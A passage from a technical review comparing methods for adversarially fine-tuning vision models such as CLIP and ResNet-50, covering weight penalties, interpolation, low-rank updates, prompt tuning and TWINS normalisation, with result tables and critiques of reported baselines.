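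Interpolation can also fail completely. In the multiplying network above, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) work equally well, but their midpoint (0, 0) always outputs 0. Interpolation makes sense only if each weight plays the same role in both networks. Researchers usually ensure this by fine-tuning one network from the other, or both from the same starting network.

### L2-SP and interpolation without attacks

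Ypsilantis and colleagues compared L2-SP and interpolation in ordinary fine-tuning. They took SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, and fine-tuned the encoder on photographs from Stanford Online Products so that pictures of the same product would get similar embeddings. They then tested how well the encoder retrieved matching images, both of products and from other domains such as cars, food and wildlife, and how well its embeddings still matched captions. The image scores are mean average precision over the first 20 results. The caption scores are the percentage of searches whose first result is right. The changes from the pretrained model, in points, were:

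| Method | Products (fine-tuning domain) | Other image domains | Images and captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | +31.0 | −6.0 | −12.8 |
| L2-SP | +28.8 | −3.0 | −7.6 |
| Interpolation, a = 0.5 | +19.5 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| Embedding penalty on ImageNet images | +30.0 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| Embedding penalty and L2-SP | +29.9 | −0.1 | −0.9 |

L2-SP prevented half of the loss on other image domains and about 40% of the loss on captions (calculated). Interpolation prevented nearly all of the loss on other image domains and close to 90% of the loss on captions, but lost more than a third of fine-tuning's gain on products. The comparison includes only one value of $a$, and a value nearer 1 would have kept more of that gain.

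When Ypsilantis and colleagues varied the strength λ of the L2-SP penalty, accuracy on food images dropped quickly at every setting except those so strong that the encoder hardly adapted to products. Moderate values did stop accuracy on unseen product images from declining late in training. Ypsilantis and colleagues note that earlier work found weight penalties effective against forgetting, and suspect that their result differs because the fine-tuning tasks were different.

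The embedding penalty did better because it used ImageNet pictures, which are unrelated to the products. With the same penalty on the product photographs, the gain on products fell to 23.6 points. L2-SP doesn't need extra pictures for training, but it does need them for choosing λ. Ypsilantis and colleagues chose λ using the average of accuracy on held-out products and held-out ImageNet images, since validating on products alone can select a model that has forgotten everything else.

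None of these runs involved adversarial images. Wang and colleagues, citing Mixout, suggest that weight penalties could also reduce overfitting in adversarial fine-tuning, but of the three methods here they tested only interpolation. It is still a guess that the results for L2-SP and Mixout carry over from ordinary to adversarial fine-tuning.

### Interpolation between robust and ordinary models

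The original CLIP has higher clean accuracy and its TeCoA version has higher robust accuracy, so interpolating between their weights might offer a good compromise. Wang and colleagues compared interpolation with PMG-AFT over 16 datasets and reported that PMG-AFT had higher clean and robust accuracy. They plot the results but give no values for interpolation, so it is unclear how far it trails.

If clean and robust accuracy in the main runs changed in proportion to $a$, a blend halfway between the original CLIP and TeCoA would have about 53.5% clean and 22.2% robust accuracy under PGD-10 at ε = 1/255 (calculated from the two models' accuracies). PMG-AFT had 55.71% and 31.95%. Its robust accuracy was five points above TeCoA's, so a blend would have to be more robust than both source models to match it.

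That does sometimes happen. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, blended classifiers trained against different kinds of attack. They call the blends soups, and allow any number of ingredients:

$$\theta^{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\theta^{i}, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

In one experiment, an $\ell_\infty$-robust network was briefly fine-tuned against $\ell_2$ attacks, and its new weights were then linearly interpolated with the original ones. The original network was not the most robust point on this line, even under the $\ell_\infty$ attacks it had trained on. For a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the best blend had a coefficient of 0.9 on the original weights. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, the best coefficient was above 1, which means extrapolating past the original network, away from the fine-tuned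 one.

The experiment most relevant to preserving knowledge started with a ViT-B/16 adversarially trained on ImageNet. This model was fine-tuned on clean images for between a third of an epoch and three epochs, and its weights were then interpolated with those of the robust original. Giving the fine-tuned weights a larger share smoothly raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, measured under 40-step Auto-PGD at 4/255. Longer fine-tuning generally produced better interpolated models, or "soups", although it presumably moved the weights further.

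A soup can also recover clean accuracy on variants of ImageNet, such as drawings, corrupted photographs and newly collected pictures. Croce and colleagues mixed three ViT-B/16 models, each robust to a different type of attack, with a fourth that they had fine-tuned on clean images for 100 epochs. They tried 460 mixtures on 1,000 labelled images from most of the datasets. The mixture with the best average scored 82.49% on ImageNet, compared with 82.64% for an ordinary model and 76.88% for the adversarially trained model. Its mean over ImageNet and seven variants was 59.46%, compared with 55.84% for the ordinary model and 56.09% for the adversarially trained one. These accuracies were measured without attacks, so they do not show how much robustness the mixture kept.

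The best mixture depended heavily on the test images. On one set, where an object's shape suggests one class and its texture another, the best soups gave the model fine-tuned on clean images a weight of −0.4, the lowest value allowed, which moved them away from that model. A soup chosen for this dataset reached 67.03%, compared with 30.47% for ordinary training.

Every model in these soups came from a robust network, whereas CLIP fine-tuning starts with an ordinary network and makes it robust. Croce and colleagues remark that short adversarial fine-tuning works poorly from an ordinary classifier. Schlarmann and colleagues later made CLIP substantially more robust in two epochs, so the remark doesn't seem to hold for every pretrained model. It remains to be shown whether performance changes as smoothly when interpolating between the weights of CLIP and its robust version.

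### Low-rank updates

Instead of limiting how far the weights move, one can limit how many numbers training may change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times k}$$

with $r$ much smaller than $d$ and $k$. For a matrix of 768 by 768 with $r = 2$, training adjusts 3,072 numbers instead of 589,824, about half of one per cent. $B$ starts at zero, so the network initially behaves exactly as it did before.

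*Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie et al., 2025) introduces AdvCLIP-LoRA, which combines LoRA with adversarial training for cases with only a few labelled images per class. The method applies LoRA to every weight matrix in both of CLIP's encoders.

1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. Take the perturbation left over from the previous iteration, move it one gradient step in the direction that raises the loss, and project it back into the permitted set.
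3. Update $A$ and $B$ to lower the loss on the perturbed images, with $W_0$ frozen.

Reusing the old perturbation avoids running a full attack for every batch. Ghiasvand and colleagues prove that the procedure approaches a stationary point, where the gradient of the worst-case loss is close to zero. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, so each attack has a single best solution. This assumption generally doesn't hold for deep networks, and a model at a stationary point could still have forgotten a great deal.

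They tested ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 models on eight datasets. Compared with LoRA without adversarial training, they report much better robustness to PGD and its one-step version, FGSM, with slightly lower clean accuracy. They adapted each model to a new task using few images and tested it on the same dataset, so the experiments don't show whether the adapted model still recognises anything else.

Low rank alone does not prevent forgetting, because it restricts the form of the change but not its size. Suppose $W_0$ is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which passes two features through unchanged. The correction with $B = (-1, 0)^\top$ and $A = (1, 0)$ has rank one, the lowest possible for a nonzero change, yet it removes the first feature. If that feature distinguished car models, the network can no longer use it. In a large network, a rank-two correction can destroy at most two directions per matrix,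 but those directions may be important.

### Visual prompts: unchanged weights, lower accuracy

Visual prompt tuning takes the restriction to its limit by changing no pretrained weights at all. Wang and colleagues learned two additions to a ViT-B/32. One is a pattern the size of the image, which they add to every picture. The other is a set of extra vectors that enter the transformer alongside the image patches. They trained these prompts on TinyImageNet with TeCoA's loss and tested with PGD-10 at ε = 1/255, as in their full fine-tuning runs. The clean accuracies, in per cent, were:

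| Dataset | Original CLIP | TeCoA, all encoder weights | TeCoA, prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (fine-tuning data) | 56.03 | 48.83 | 44.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.52 | 66.79 | 53.51 |
| Oxford Pets | 85.93 | 70.31 | 33.20 |
| ImageNet | 61.99 | 43.67 | 15.82 |
| Food101 | 75.00 | 52.81 | 15.85 |
| Stanford Cars | 55.27 | 37.89 | 3.32 |
| Mean of 16 | 59.98 | 46.99 | 28.50 |

The pretrained weights did not change, but clean accuracy fell by 31.5 points, compared with 13.0 for full fine-tuning (calculated differences). Mean robust accuracy was 18.27%, less than a point above the original CLIP's 17.38% and far below the 26.96% of full fine-tuning.

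A model's answer depends on its input as well as its weights, so a prompt can change the answer even when the weights stay fixed. Suppose a classifier has the single weight 2 and answers "cat" when $2x$ exceeds 1. An input of 0.8 gives 1.6, so the answer is "cat". If a prompt adds −0.5 to every input, the classifier computes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and the answer changes, though the weight is still 2. CLIP's prompts likewise alter the input for every image of every dataset. The extra vectors also change what later layers receive, because each layer's attention mixes them with the patches. The attacker may change a pixel by only 1/255, but TeCoA's loss does not limit the size of the prompt.

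The pattern across datasets fits this explanation. The prompts kept 80% of the original accuracy on TinyImageNet's 200 classes but only about a quarter on ImageNet's 1,000 (calculated figures), although TinyImageNet's classes come from ImageNet. Training rewards any change that separates the 200 classes under attack, even if it merges all the others. Full fine-tuning can adjust many of the encoder's features slightly, whereas a prompt acts only through the input and may only be able to shift them crudely.

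Wang and colleagues attribute the low accuracies to the small number of parameters in the prompts. That could explain the missing robustness but not the loss of clean accuracy, because prompts set to zero would have left the original 59.98% almost unchanged. The training settings, such as the learning rate of 40, may also have contributed, but the reported results don't include the size of the prompts or a run at a lower learning rate.

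The prompts also failed when Wang and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-100 instead of TinyImageNet. Mean clean accuracy was 35.36%, compared with 55.95% for full fine-tuning. Mean robust accuracy was 15.81%, lower than the 17.75% of the original CLIP with no defence.

Constraining the outputs helped, unlike the earlier constraints on the weights. With the same encoder weights in both runs, adding PMG-AFT's two terms to the TinyImageNet prompts raised clean accuracy from 28.50% to 36.03% and robust accuracy from 18.27% to 22.74%. The terms recovered about 24% of the clean accuracy that the prompts had lost (our calculation).

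### CAPT: prompts guided by a frozen CLIP

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning*, still prefer prompts to full fine-tuning, which they consider inefficient and liable to destroy what pretraining taught the weights. They accept that prompts overfit too. Their remedy, CAPT (consistency-guided adversarial prompt tuning), learns prompts in the first nine layers of both encoders and uses a frozen CLIP as a guide. Its loss is

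$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x) + \lambda\big[(1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{adv}}\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{clean}}) + \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{adv}}\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{frozen}})\big]$$

The first term teaches the model to classify clean images. The others pull its predictions on the attacked image towards both its own and the frozen model's predictions on the clean image. In the experiments, λ is 100, which gives these terms a large weight.

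The balance α varies by image and is meant to favor the more reliable reference. The printed formula is $\alpha = p_{\mathrm{own}}/(p_{\mathrm{own}} + p_{\mathrm{frozen}})$, where each $p$ is the probability that a model gives the correct class on the clean image. If the frozen model gives 0.8 and the prompted model 0.4, then α = 0.4/1.2, or one third. The frozen model is more reliable here but gets the smaller weight, contrary to the stated aim. Either the formula contains a misprint or the weighting works differently from the description.

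CAPT does not start from CLIP's original image encoder. It starts from a ViT-B/32 that TeCoA has already made robust, and so the prompts are adapting an encoder whose weights have moved. Yang and colleagues trained them on ImageNet with 16 images per class at ε = 4/255 and tested with PGD-100 at the same bound. Each entry below gives clean and robust accuracy in per cent:

| Test data | Hand-written text prompts | CAPT without frozen guide | CAPT |
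|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 39.86 / 10.28 | 60.53 / 18.45 | 60.98 / 21.73 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 32.74 / 7.49 | 51.04 / 14.08 | 51.05 / 17.04 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 17.40 / 7.21 | 27.26 / 15.24 | 27.01 / 15.67 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 21.46 / 5.80 | 31.08 / 12.36 | 31.45 / 13.38 |

Learned prompts raised both accuracies considerably, so prompt tuning can avoid the damage that Wang and colleagues found. But the frozen guide barely changed clean accuracy and added 0.4 to 3.3 points of robust accuracy (calculated). Most of CAPT's advantage came from the learned prompts and the other loss terms. All four datasets use ImageNet's classes, so this comparison measures how well the prompts work on unfamiliar kinds of images, but cannot show whether accuracy on other classes fell.

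An ablation on Stanford Cars, again with 16 images per class, measured the effect of each loss term. Training on attacked images alone gave 44.35% clean and 36.70% robust accuracy, while training on clean images alone gave 74.97% clean and 8.47% robust accuracy. Adding a term that matches the model's own clean predictions raised robust accuracy to 33.24%, and adding one that matches the frozen model's predictions instead raised it to 29.44%. With both terms, CAPT reached 76.07% clean and 35.65% robust accuracy, nearly as robust as training on attacked images alone and far more accurate on clean ones. These values differ from CAPT's main results for the dataset at both 1/255 and 4/255, so the ablation probably used other settings.

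Prompts trained on very little data can reduce robustness. At ε = 1/255, the TeCoA encoder with hand-written text prompts had 38.49% robust accuracy on ImageNet. CAPT trained with one image per class had 29.87%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. It needed 16 images per class to reach 38.93%, and reached 43.07% with 100.

### Short schedules as an implicit limit

Training for less time also limits how far the weights can go, without any extra term in the loss. If step $t$ moves the weights by $\eta_t u_t$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, then after $T$ steps

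$$\|\theta_T-\theta_0\| \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\,\|u_t\|$$

so fewer steps and smaller learning rates give a tighter limit.

Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, base their method on this kind of restraint. They train a classifier on clean images, then fine-tune it adversarially for only ten epochs. The learning rate starts low so that the network can begin learning from attacked images without overwriting what it has already learned. It then rises smoothly and falls quickly to avoid overfitting. In a preliminary experiment with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they varied how long the learning rate stayed constant between reductions. Longer intervals made the network more robust on training images but less robust on test images.

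Their main results used PGD with 20 steps for testing, at ε = 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 2/255 for ImageNet. Each entry gives clean and robust accuracy in per cent:

| Data | Full adversarial training | Ten-epoch fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.25 / 45.84 | 88.15 / 51.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62 / 20.50 | 68.15 / 23.29 |
| ImageNet | 68.0 / 45.0 | 69.5 / 43.0 |

The experiments used wide residual networks for CIFAR and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Fine-tuning took roughly a tenth of the time: 486 minutes instead of 5,418 on CIFAR-10, and 32 hours instead of about 280 on ImageNet.

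Much of the gain in robustness on CIFAR-10 comes from a weak baseline. Rice, Wong and Kolter's early-stopped network reached 57.7% accuracy under a 20-step attack (computed from its error rate), six points above Jeddi and colleagues' fine-tuned network, though the architectures differed. The time saving is more credible.

Jeddi and colleagues also started from a ResNet-50 that had learned from around a billion additional images. After the same ten epochs on ImageNet, it had 74.5% clean and 50.5% robust accuracy, compared with 69.5% and 43.0% for the standard ResNet-50. Evidently, some of the benefit of broader pretraining survived adversarial fine-tuning. However, they measured accuracy only on ImageNet, which was also the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on other datasets may have fallen, as CLIP's did considerably after only two epochs of TeCoA.

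## Keeping normalisation statistics from a robust pretrained network

When the pretrained network is already robust, the main thing to preserve is its robustness. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) investigated which parts of a network robustness depends on. They took WideResNets adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, reset the last few blocks, and retrained those blocks on clean images. Retraining only the final layers did not reduce robustness. As they retrained more blocks, robustness suddenly dropped, so it seems to depend mainly on the features that the earlier layers compute.

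The simplest way to keep those features is to freeze everything except the classification layer. Shafahi and colleagues transferred a robust CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10 this way, training the new layer without adversarial images. The network reached 72.05% accuracy on clean images and 17.70% under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255. An ordinary CIFAR-100 network transferred the same way reached 83.05% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

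To win back some clean accuracy, they then let all the layers train but penalised changes in the features. They adapted Learning without Forgetting, a method from continual learning that trains a network on new data while keeping its old outputs for that data. Their loss is

$$L\big(w^\top g_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda\,\|g_\theta(x) - g_{\mathrm{pre}}(x)\|_2$$

where $g_\theta(x)$ is the second-last layer's output, $g_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the same layer in the frozen copy, and $w$ is the new classification layer. All the images are clean. The targets never change, so one pass through the frozen copy before training is enough. Moving from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 gave these accuracies, in per cent:

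| Penalty weight λ | Clean | Robust (PGD-20, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07 | 0.61 |
| 0.001 | 86.15 | 4.70 |
| 0.0025 | 81.90 | 15.42 |
| 0.005 | 79.35 | 17.61 |
| 0.1 | 73.39 | 18.62 |
| Features frozen | 72.05 | 17.70 |

Ordinary fine-tuning with almost no penalty destroyed the robustness. At λ = 0.005, the network was as robust as with frozen features and had 7.3 points more clean accuracy (calculated). But its robust accuracy of 17.6% is low compared with the 45.84% that full adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave under the same attack. Transferring robustness without adversarial fine-tuning makes most sense when data is scarce. With very few training images per class, retraining only the last layer of a robust ImageNet network gave better clean and robust accuracy than adversarial fine-tuning.

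### The same penalty with adversarial fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues asked whether such a penalty still helps when fine-tuning does use attacks. The ImageNet training of their robust ResNet-50 used attacks at ε = 4/255, and fine-tuning used 8/255. Their version of Learning without Forgetting uses the attacked image $\tilde x$ throughout:

$$L\big(w^\top g_\theta(\tilde x), y\big) + \lambda\,\|g_\theta(\tilde x) - g_{\mathrm{pre}}(\tilde x)\|_2$$

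They also tried joint training, which mixes selected pretraining images back in:

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in P} L\big(w^\top g_\theta(\tilde x), y\big) + \lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in Q} L\big(w_Q^\top g_\theta(\tilde x), y\big)$$

Here $P$ is the fine-tuning data and $Q$ is the ImageNet selection, which has its own classification layer $w_Q$. The network must therefore stay robust on its old task while it learns the new one.

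On CIFAR-10, neither method improved on plain adversarial training in clean accuracy or in robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. On Caltech-256, both raised clean accuracy slightly but lowered robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest that the constraints are too strong and interfere with learning the new task.

That explanation is incomplete. They tried weights from 0.00001 to 0.1 for the feature penalty and kept the model with the best robust accuracy. If the penalty were merely too strong, the lowest weight should have done best, because the penalty has hardly any effect there. The selected weight on Caltech-256 was 0.01, a thousand times the minimum. The differences may partly be noise. The targets may also be poor, because the frozen copy was trained against attacks at 4/255 but here receives attacks at 8/255.

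### How TWINS works

Liu and colleagues therefore tried to preserve something much smaller, the averages stored in the network's batch-normalisation layers. A ResNet has many such layers. Each one takes a value $h$ that the previous layer computed and rescales it:

$$\tilde h = \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean μ from each value, divides by a standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale and shift. During training, the layer computes μ and σ over the current batch. It also keeps running averages of both and uses these at test time instead. After pretraining, the averages describe how the network responded to ImageNet.

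Suppose a unit outputs 4, 6 and 8 for three images. The batch mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.63, so ordinary batch normalisation gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the pretraining mean was 5 and the standard deviation was 2, normalising with the stored statistics gives −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. This preserves the information that these images activate the unit more on average than ImageNet images did, which normalising by the batch removes.

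TWINS (two-wing normalisation) trains with both kinds of statistics. It runs two networks, the Adaptive Net and the Frozen Net, which share all their weights and differ only in how they normalise. In the Frozen Net, only the means and standard deviations used for normalisation stay fixed, while the weights still change during training.

1. Run PGD on the whole batch, attacking the Adaptive Net.
2. Pass half of the attacked images through the Adaptive Net, which normalises with the current batch and updates its running averages.
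3. Pass the other half through the Frozen Net, which normalises with the pretraining means and deviations.
4. Add the two losses and update the shared weights.

For a batch of $B$ images the combined loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{B/2} L\big(f_{\mathrm{adaptive}}(\tilde x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda\sum_{i=B/2+1}^{B} L\big(f_{\mathrm{frozen}}(\tilde x_i), y_i\big)$$

Splitting the batch keeps training compute close to that of plain adversarial training. Only the Adaptive Net classifies images after training, so testing requires no extra compute.

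No term in this loss penalises changes to the features or weights. The loss only requires the shared weights to work with both the old and new statistics.

### Why gradient size depends on weight length

Fixed statistics also change how the network trains. Take a unit with weight vector $w$ and inputs $h$, whose mean and covariance over the batch are $m$ and $S$. After batch normalisation its output is

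$$\frac{w^\top(h-m)}{\sqrt{w^\top S\,w}}$$

Multiplying $w$ by a positive number $c$ multiplies the top and the bottom by $c$, so the output stays the same and $L(cw) = L(w)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $w$ gives $c\,\nabla L(cw) = \nabla L(w)$. If $u$ is the vector of length one in the direction of $w$, it follows that

$$\|\nabla L(w)\| = \frac{\|\nabla L(u)\|}{\|w\|}$$

If the gradient at $u$ has length 1, it has length 0.2 at a weight vector of length 5 and 0.4 at one of length 2.5. Halving the weights doubles the gradient, although the network computes the same function. Weight decay shrinks the weights during training, so the gradients and their random variation between batches both grow, without the gradients pointing in a better direction.

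In the Frozen Net, the output is $(w^\top h - \mu_{\mathrm{pre}})/\sigma_{\mathrm{pre}}$, with constants for the mean and deviation. The gradient is

$$\nabla_w L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde h}\cdot\frac{h}{\sigma_{\mathrm{pre}}}$$

The gradient no longer contains the factor $1/\|w\|$, so shrinking the weights no longer enlarges it automatically. The length of $w$ still affects the gradient indirectly, because it changes the output and therefore the slope $\partial L/\partial\tilde h$.

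Liu and colleagues measured gradients on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256 and found that TWINS produced much larger ones than adversarial training. The variation of the gradients relative to their mean was similar for the two methods on CIFAR-10 and lower for TWINS on the other two datasets. According to Liu and colleagues, the larger gradients move the network away from its starting weights faster, and the lower relative variation reduces robust overfitting. The derivation shows that the two halves of the batch produce different kinds of gradient, but it does not predict either of these measurements.

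### Results on five datasets

Liu and colleagues compared TWINS with plain adversarial training on five datasets, including CUB (200 bird species) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds). Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The last column gives the gain in robust accuracy, calculated from their three-run averages for each method.

| Dataset | Clean, plain | Clean, TWINS | Robust, plain | Robust, TWINS | Robust gain, three runs |
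|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.77 | 91.24 | 48.46 | 49.81 | +1.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.48 | 70.72 | 23.47 | 26.73 | +1.13 |
| Caltech-256 | 75.90 | 76.86 | 43.85 | 43.69 | −0.96 |
| CUB | 65.74 | 68.09 | 22.82 | 22.33 | −1.36 |
| Stanford Dogs | 60.09 | 64.98 | 12.30 | 14.37 | +2.05 |

In the main comparison, TWINS raised clean accuracy by a mean of 2.18 points and robust accuracy by 1.21 points. Clean accuracy improved on every dataset, but robust accuracy fell slightly on Caltech-256 and CUB. Those losses are larger in the three-run averages, where the mean robust gain falls to 0.46 points and the mean clean gain rises to 2.7 (both calculated). The averages are more reliable because the main figures came from the more robust of two runs for each method.

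TWINS's large gain in robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 depends on a baseline whose weight decay happened to work poorly. Liu and colleagues also trained that baseline with three other weight decay values, and all three gave higher robust accuracy than the 23.47% in the main comparison. With ten times the weight decay, plain adversarial training reached 26.69%, level with TWINS, though its clean accuracy fell to 67.92%.

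TWINS reduced robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under PGD-10 fell 0.83 points from the best epoch to the final one, compared with 2.43 points for plain adversarial training. The drop was also smaller on the other four datasets. But early stopping would provide much of the same benefit. TWINS led by an average of 1.8 points under PGD-10 at the final epoch, but when each method is measured at its best epoch, the average lead shrinks to 0.6 points (calculated), and TWINS falls slightly behind on Caltech-256 and Stanford Dogs.

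Compared with TRADES alone, combining TWINS with TRADES raised mean clean accuracy by 1.46 points and mean robust accuracy by 0.69 points. However, it lowered robust accuracy on Caltech-256 by 1.62 points and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.45 points.

Another group's retest supports the smaller estimates. *AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2023) compared TWINS with a TRADES-style loss on the same five datasets and a texture dataset, keeping the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy. TWINS was ahead on every dataset, but its mean gain under AutoAttack at 8/255 was only 0.5 points with a ResNet-50 and 0.6 with a ResNet-18. Clean accuracy rose by 2.3 and 3.0 points (all four figures are calculated). TWINS therefore seems mainly to improve clean accuracy, with equal or slightly better robustness.

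Xu and colleagues attribute the remaining difficulty to a conflict between the clean and adversarial losses, whose gradients often point in very different directions. Their method, AutoLoRa, adds a low-rank branch that learns from clean images and supplies target predictions for the attacked ones. The main weights learn only from the adversarial loss, and the branch is not needed at test time. With a ResNet-50, AutoLoRa's accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 1.2 points higher than that of TWINS, and its clean accuracy was about the same (calculated).

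### How much the pretraining statistics matter

Liu and colleagues tested whether the pretraining statistics carry useful information by replacing them in the Frozen Net with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Clean and robust accuracy both fell below those of unmodified TWINS. This version still beat plain adversarial training in some respects on CIFAR-100 and Stanford Dogs, so part of the benefit does not come from the pretraining statistics.

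The control probably exaggerates the value of the pretraining averages. The shared weights were trained with those averages, so setting the Frozen Net's mean to 0 and deviation to 1 removes information and may also put every layer's output on the wrong scale from the start.

A variant that Liu and colleagues call warmup gives a fairer comparison. Before training, it updates the Frozen Net's statistics for one epoch on attacked images from the new dataset, with a momentum of 0.1. If each batch replaces a tenth of the stored average, as is usual, less than 1% of the ImageNet averages remains even on CUB, which has only 47 batches per epoch (calculated). Compared with adversarial training, this variant improved clean accuracy by 2.8 points and robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.0 point on average. These gains are close to those of TWINS with the original statistics, so having suitable fixed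 statistics appears to matter more than keeping the ones from pretraining.

Xu and colleagues also tested TWINS starting from an ordinary ResNet-18, whose statistics cannot hold information about adversarial robustness. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255 was 26.24% with TWINS and 13.33% without it. This gap is suspiciously large, because the baseline had only 30.62% clean accuracy and may have trained badly. On the texture dataset, the gain was 1.5 points.

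### Random, ordinary and robust starting points

The choice of starting network makes a much larger difference than TWINS does. Liu and colleagues ran plain adversarial training from three starting points. Each entry gives clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255, in per cent:

| Starting network (ResNet-50) | Caltech-256 | CUB | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 48.99 / 31.78 | 12.38 / 3.73 | 7.27 / 3.59 |
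| Ordinary ImageNet pretraining | 64.66 / 39.86 | 53.30 / 19.68 | 41.99 / 13.32 |
| Robust ImageNet pretraining | 75.90 / 48.37 | 65.74 / 26.60 | 60.09 / 19.80 |

The randomly initialised networks trained for twice as many epochs and still performed far worse. Robust pretraining improved robust accuracy by 6.5 to 8.5 points over ordinary pretraining, and clean accuracy by 11 to 18 points (calculated).

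Transformers show a similar pattern. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) adversarially fine-tuned all the weights of a ViT-B/16 at 8/255 and tested it with PGD-10 at the same bound. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy was 36.68% after robust ImageNet pretraining and 25.91% after ordinary ImageNet pretraining. Starting from a CLIP image encoder gave only 5.29%, so CLIP's much larger pretraining set did not make up for its lack of robust pretraining. They attached a new classification layer to the encoder and did not use CLIP's texts, so this result is only weak evidence about TeCoA. On CIFAR-10, which has thousands of training images per class, robust accuracy was only about a point higher with robust pretraining than with ordinary pretraining.

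A randomly initialised classification layer can also damage a robust network, since its early gradients may push the features in arbitrary directions. Hua and colleagues therefore first train that layer adversarially with the rest of the network frozen, then fine-tune the whole network. With a Swin-B, another vision transformer, this raised mean accuracy over the same five datasets from 76.28% to 84.01% on clean images and from 40.04% to 46.25% under PGD-10 at 8/255.

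Two thirds of both gains (calculated) come from Stanford Dogs, whose photographs and breeds come from ImageNet, so the robust network had already learned to recognise these dogs. Training only the classification layer gave 91.55% clean and 45.45% robust accuracy on this dataset, and fine-tuning the whole network afterwards changed robust accuracy by 0.12 points. Most of the improvement there came from leaving the pretrained features unchanged. TWINS also had its largest clean gain on Stanford Dogs.

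Liu and colleagues call robust pretraining indispensable, which later evidence contradicts. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets after adversarial fine-tuning with perturbations of up to 4/255. It ranked them on clean images, common corruptions and AutoAttack under three kinds of perturbation bound. Robustly pretrained networks took the top three places when fine-tuning lasted five epochs or changed only the classification layer. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best of them came ninth, and a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with ordinary pretraining on ImageNet-22k came first. The robust networks had seen only the smaller ImageNet-1k, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of robust pretraining, but it does show that a good network with ordinary pretraining can catch up with enough fine-tuning.

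Some of the poor results from ordinary networks may also be due to how researchers fine-tuned them. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) found that such networks often adapt to the new task only late in adversarial fine-tuning, and sometimes perform hardly better than chance. The paper proposes changing ε during training, and reports that this improves both clean and robust accuracy.

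### Vision transformers have no stored statistics

TWINS depends on batch normalisation, but vision transformers generally use layer normalisation. Layer normalisation computes a mean and standard deviation across the features of each input, both in training and at test time. It keeps no averages over a dataset, so a Frozen Net would have no pretrained statistics to use. One could record average means and standard deviations on the pretraining data and use them to normalise a second branch, but that would be a new method.

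Liu and colleagues propose extending TWINS to transformers and argue that the relation between weight length and gradient size also holds for layer normalisation. The relation holds when normalisation directly follows the weights. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) notes that transformers may place normalisation before or after the attention layers. When it comes before, the network adds the attention layer's output to that layer's input before normalising again. Doubling the layer's weights then changes the sum, so normalisation no longer cancels the doubling.

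TWINS still appears to be untested on vision transformers. Hua and colleagues list its published ResNet-50 results beside their own for Swin-B. Plain adversarial fine-tuning of Swin-B does better on average, but the difference in architecture could explain that. In their closest experiment, they did the reverse of TWINS, training only the bias terms and the classification layer of the robust Swin-B and freezing all other weights. Mean accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255 was 43.74%, compared with 40.04% for full fine-tuning. Without Stanford Dogs, the gain shrinks to 0.1 points, and clean accuracy is 1.9 points lower (calculated).

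## Reusing the data and objective of pretraining

Most of the methods above train on a narrow labelled dataset and restrain the network as it learns. Xing and colleagues instead attribute forgetting mainly to the change of data and task, and propose continuing pretraining with adversarial images. CLIP learned to match web images with their individual texts. TeCoA trains it on 1,000 classes and pulls every photograph of a class towards the same short sentence, so nothing in the loss preserves the differences between those photographs.

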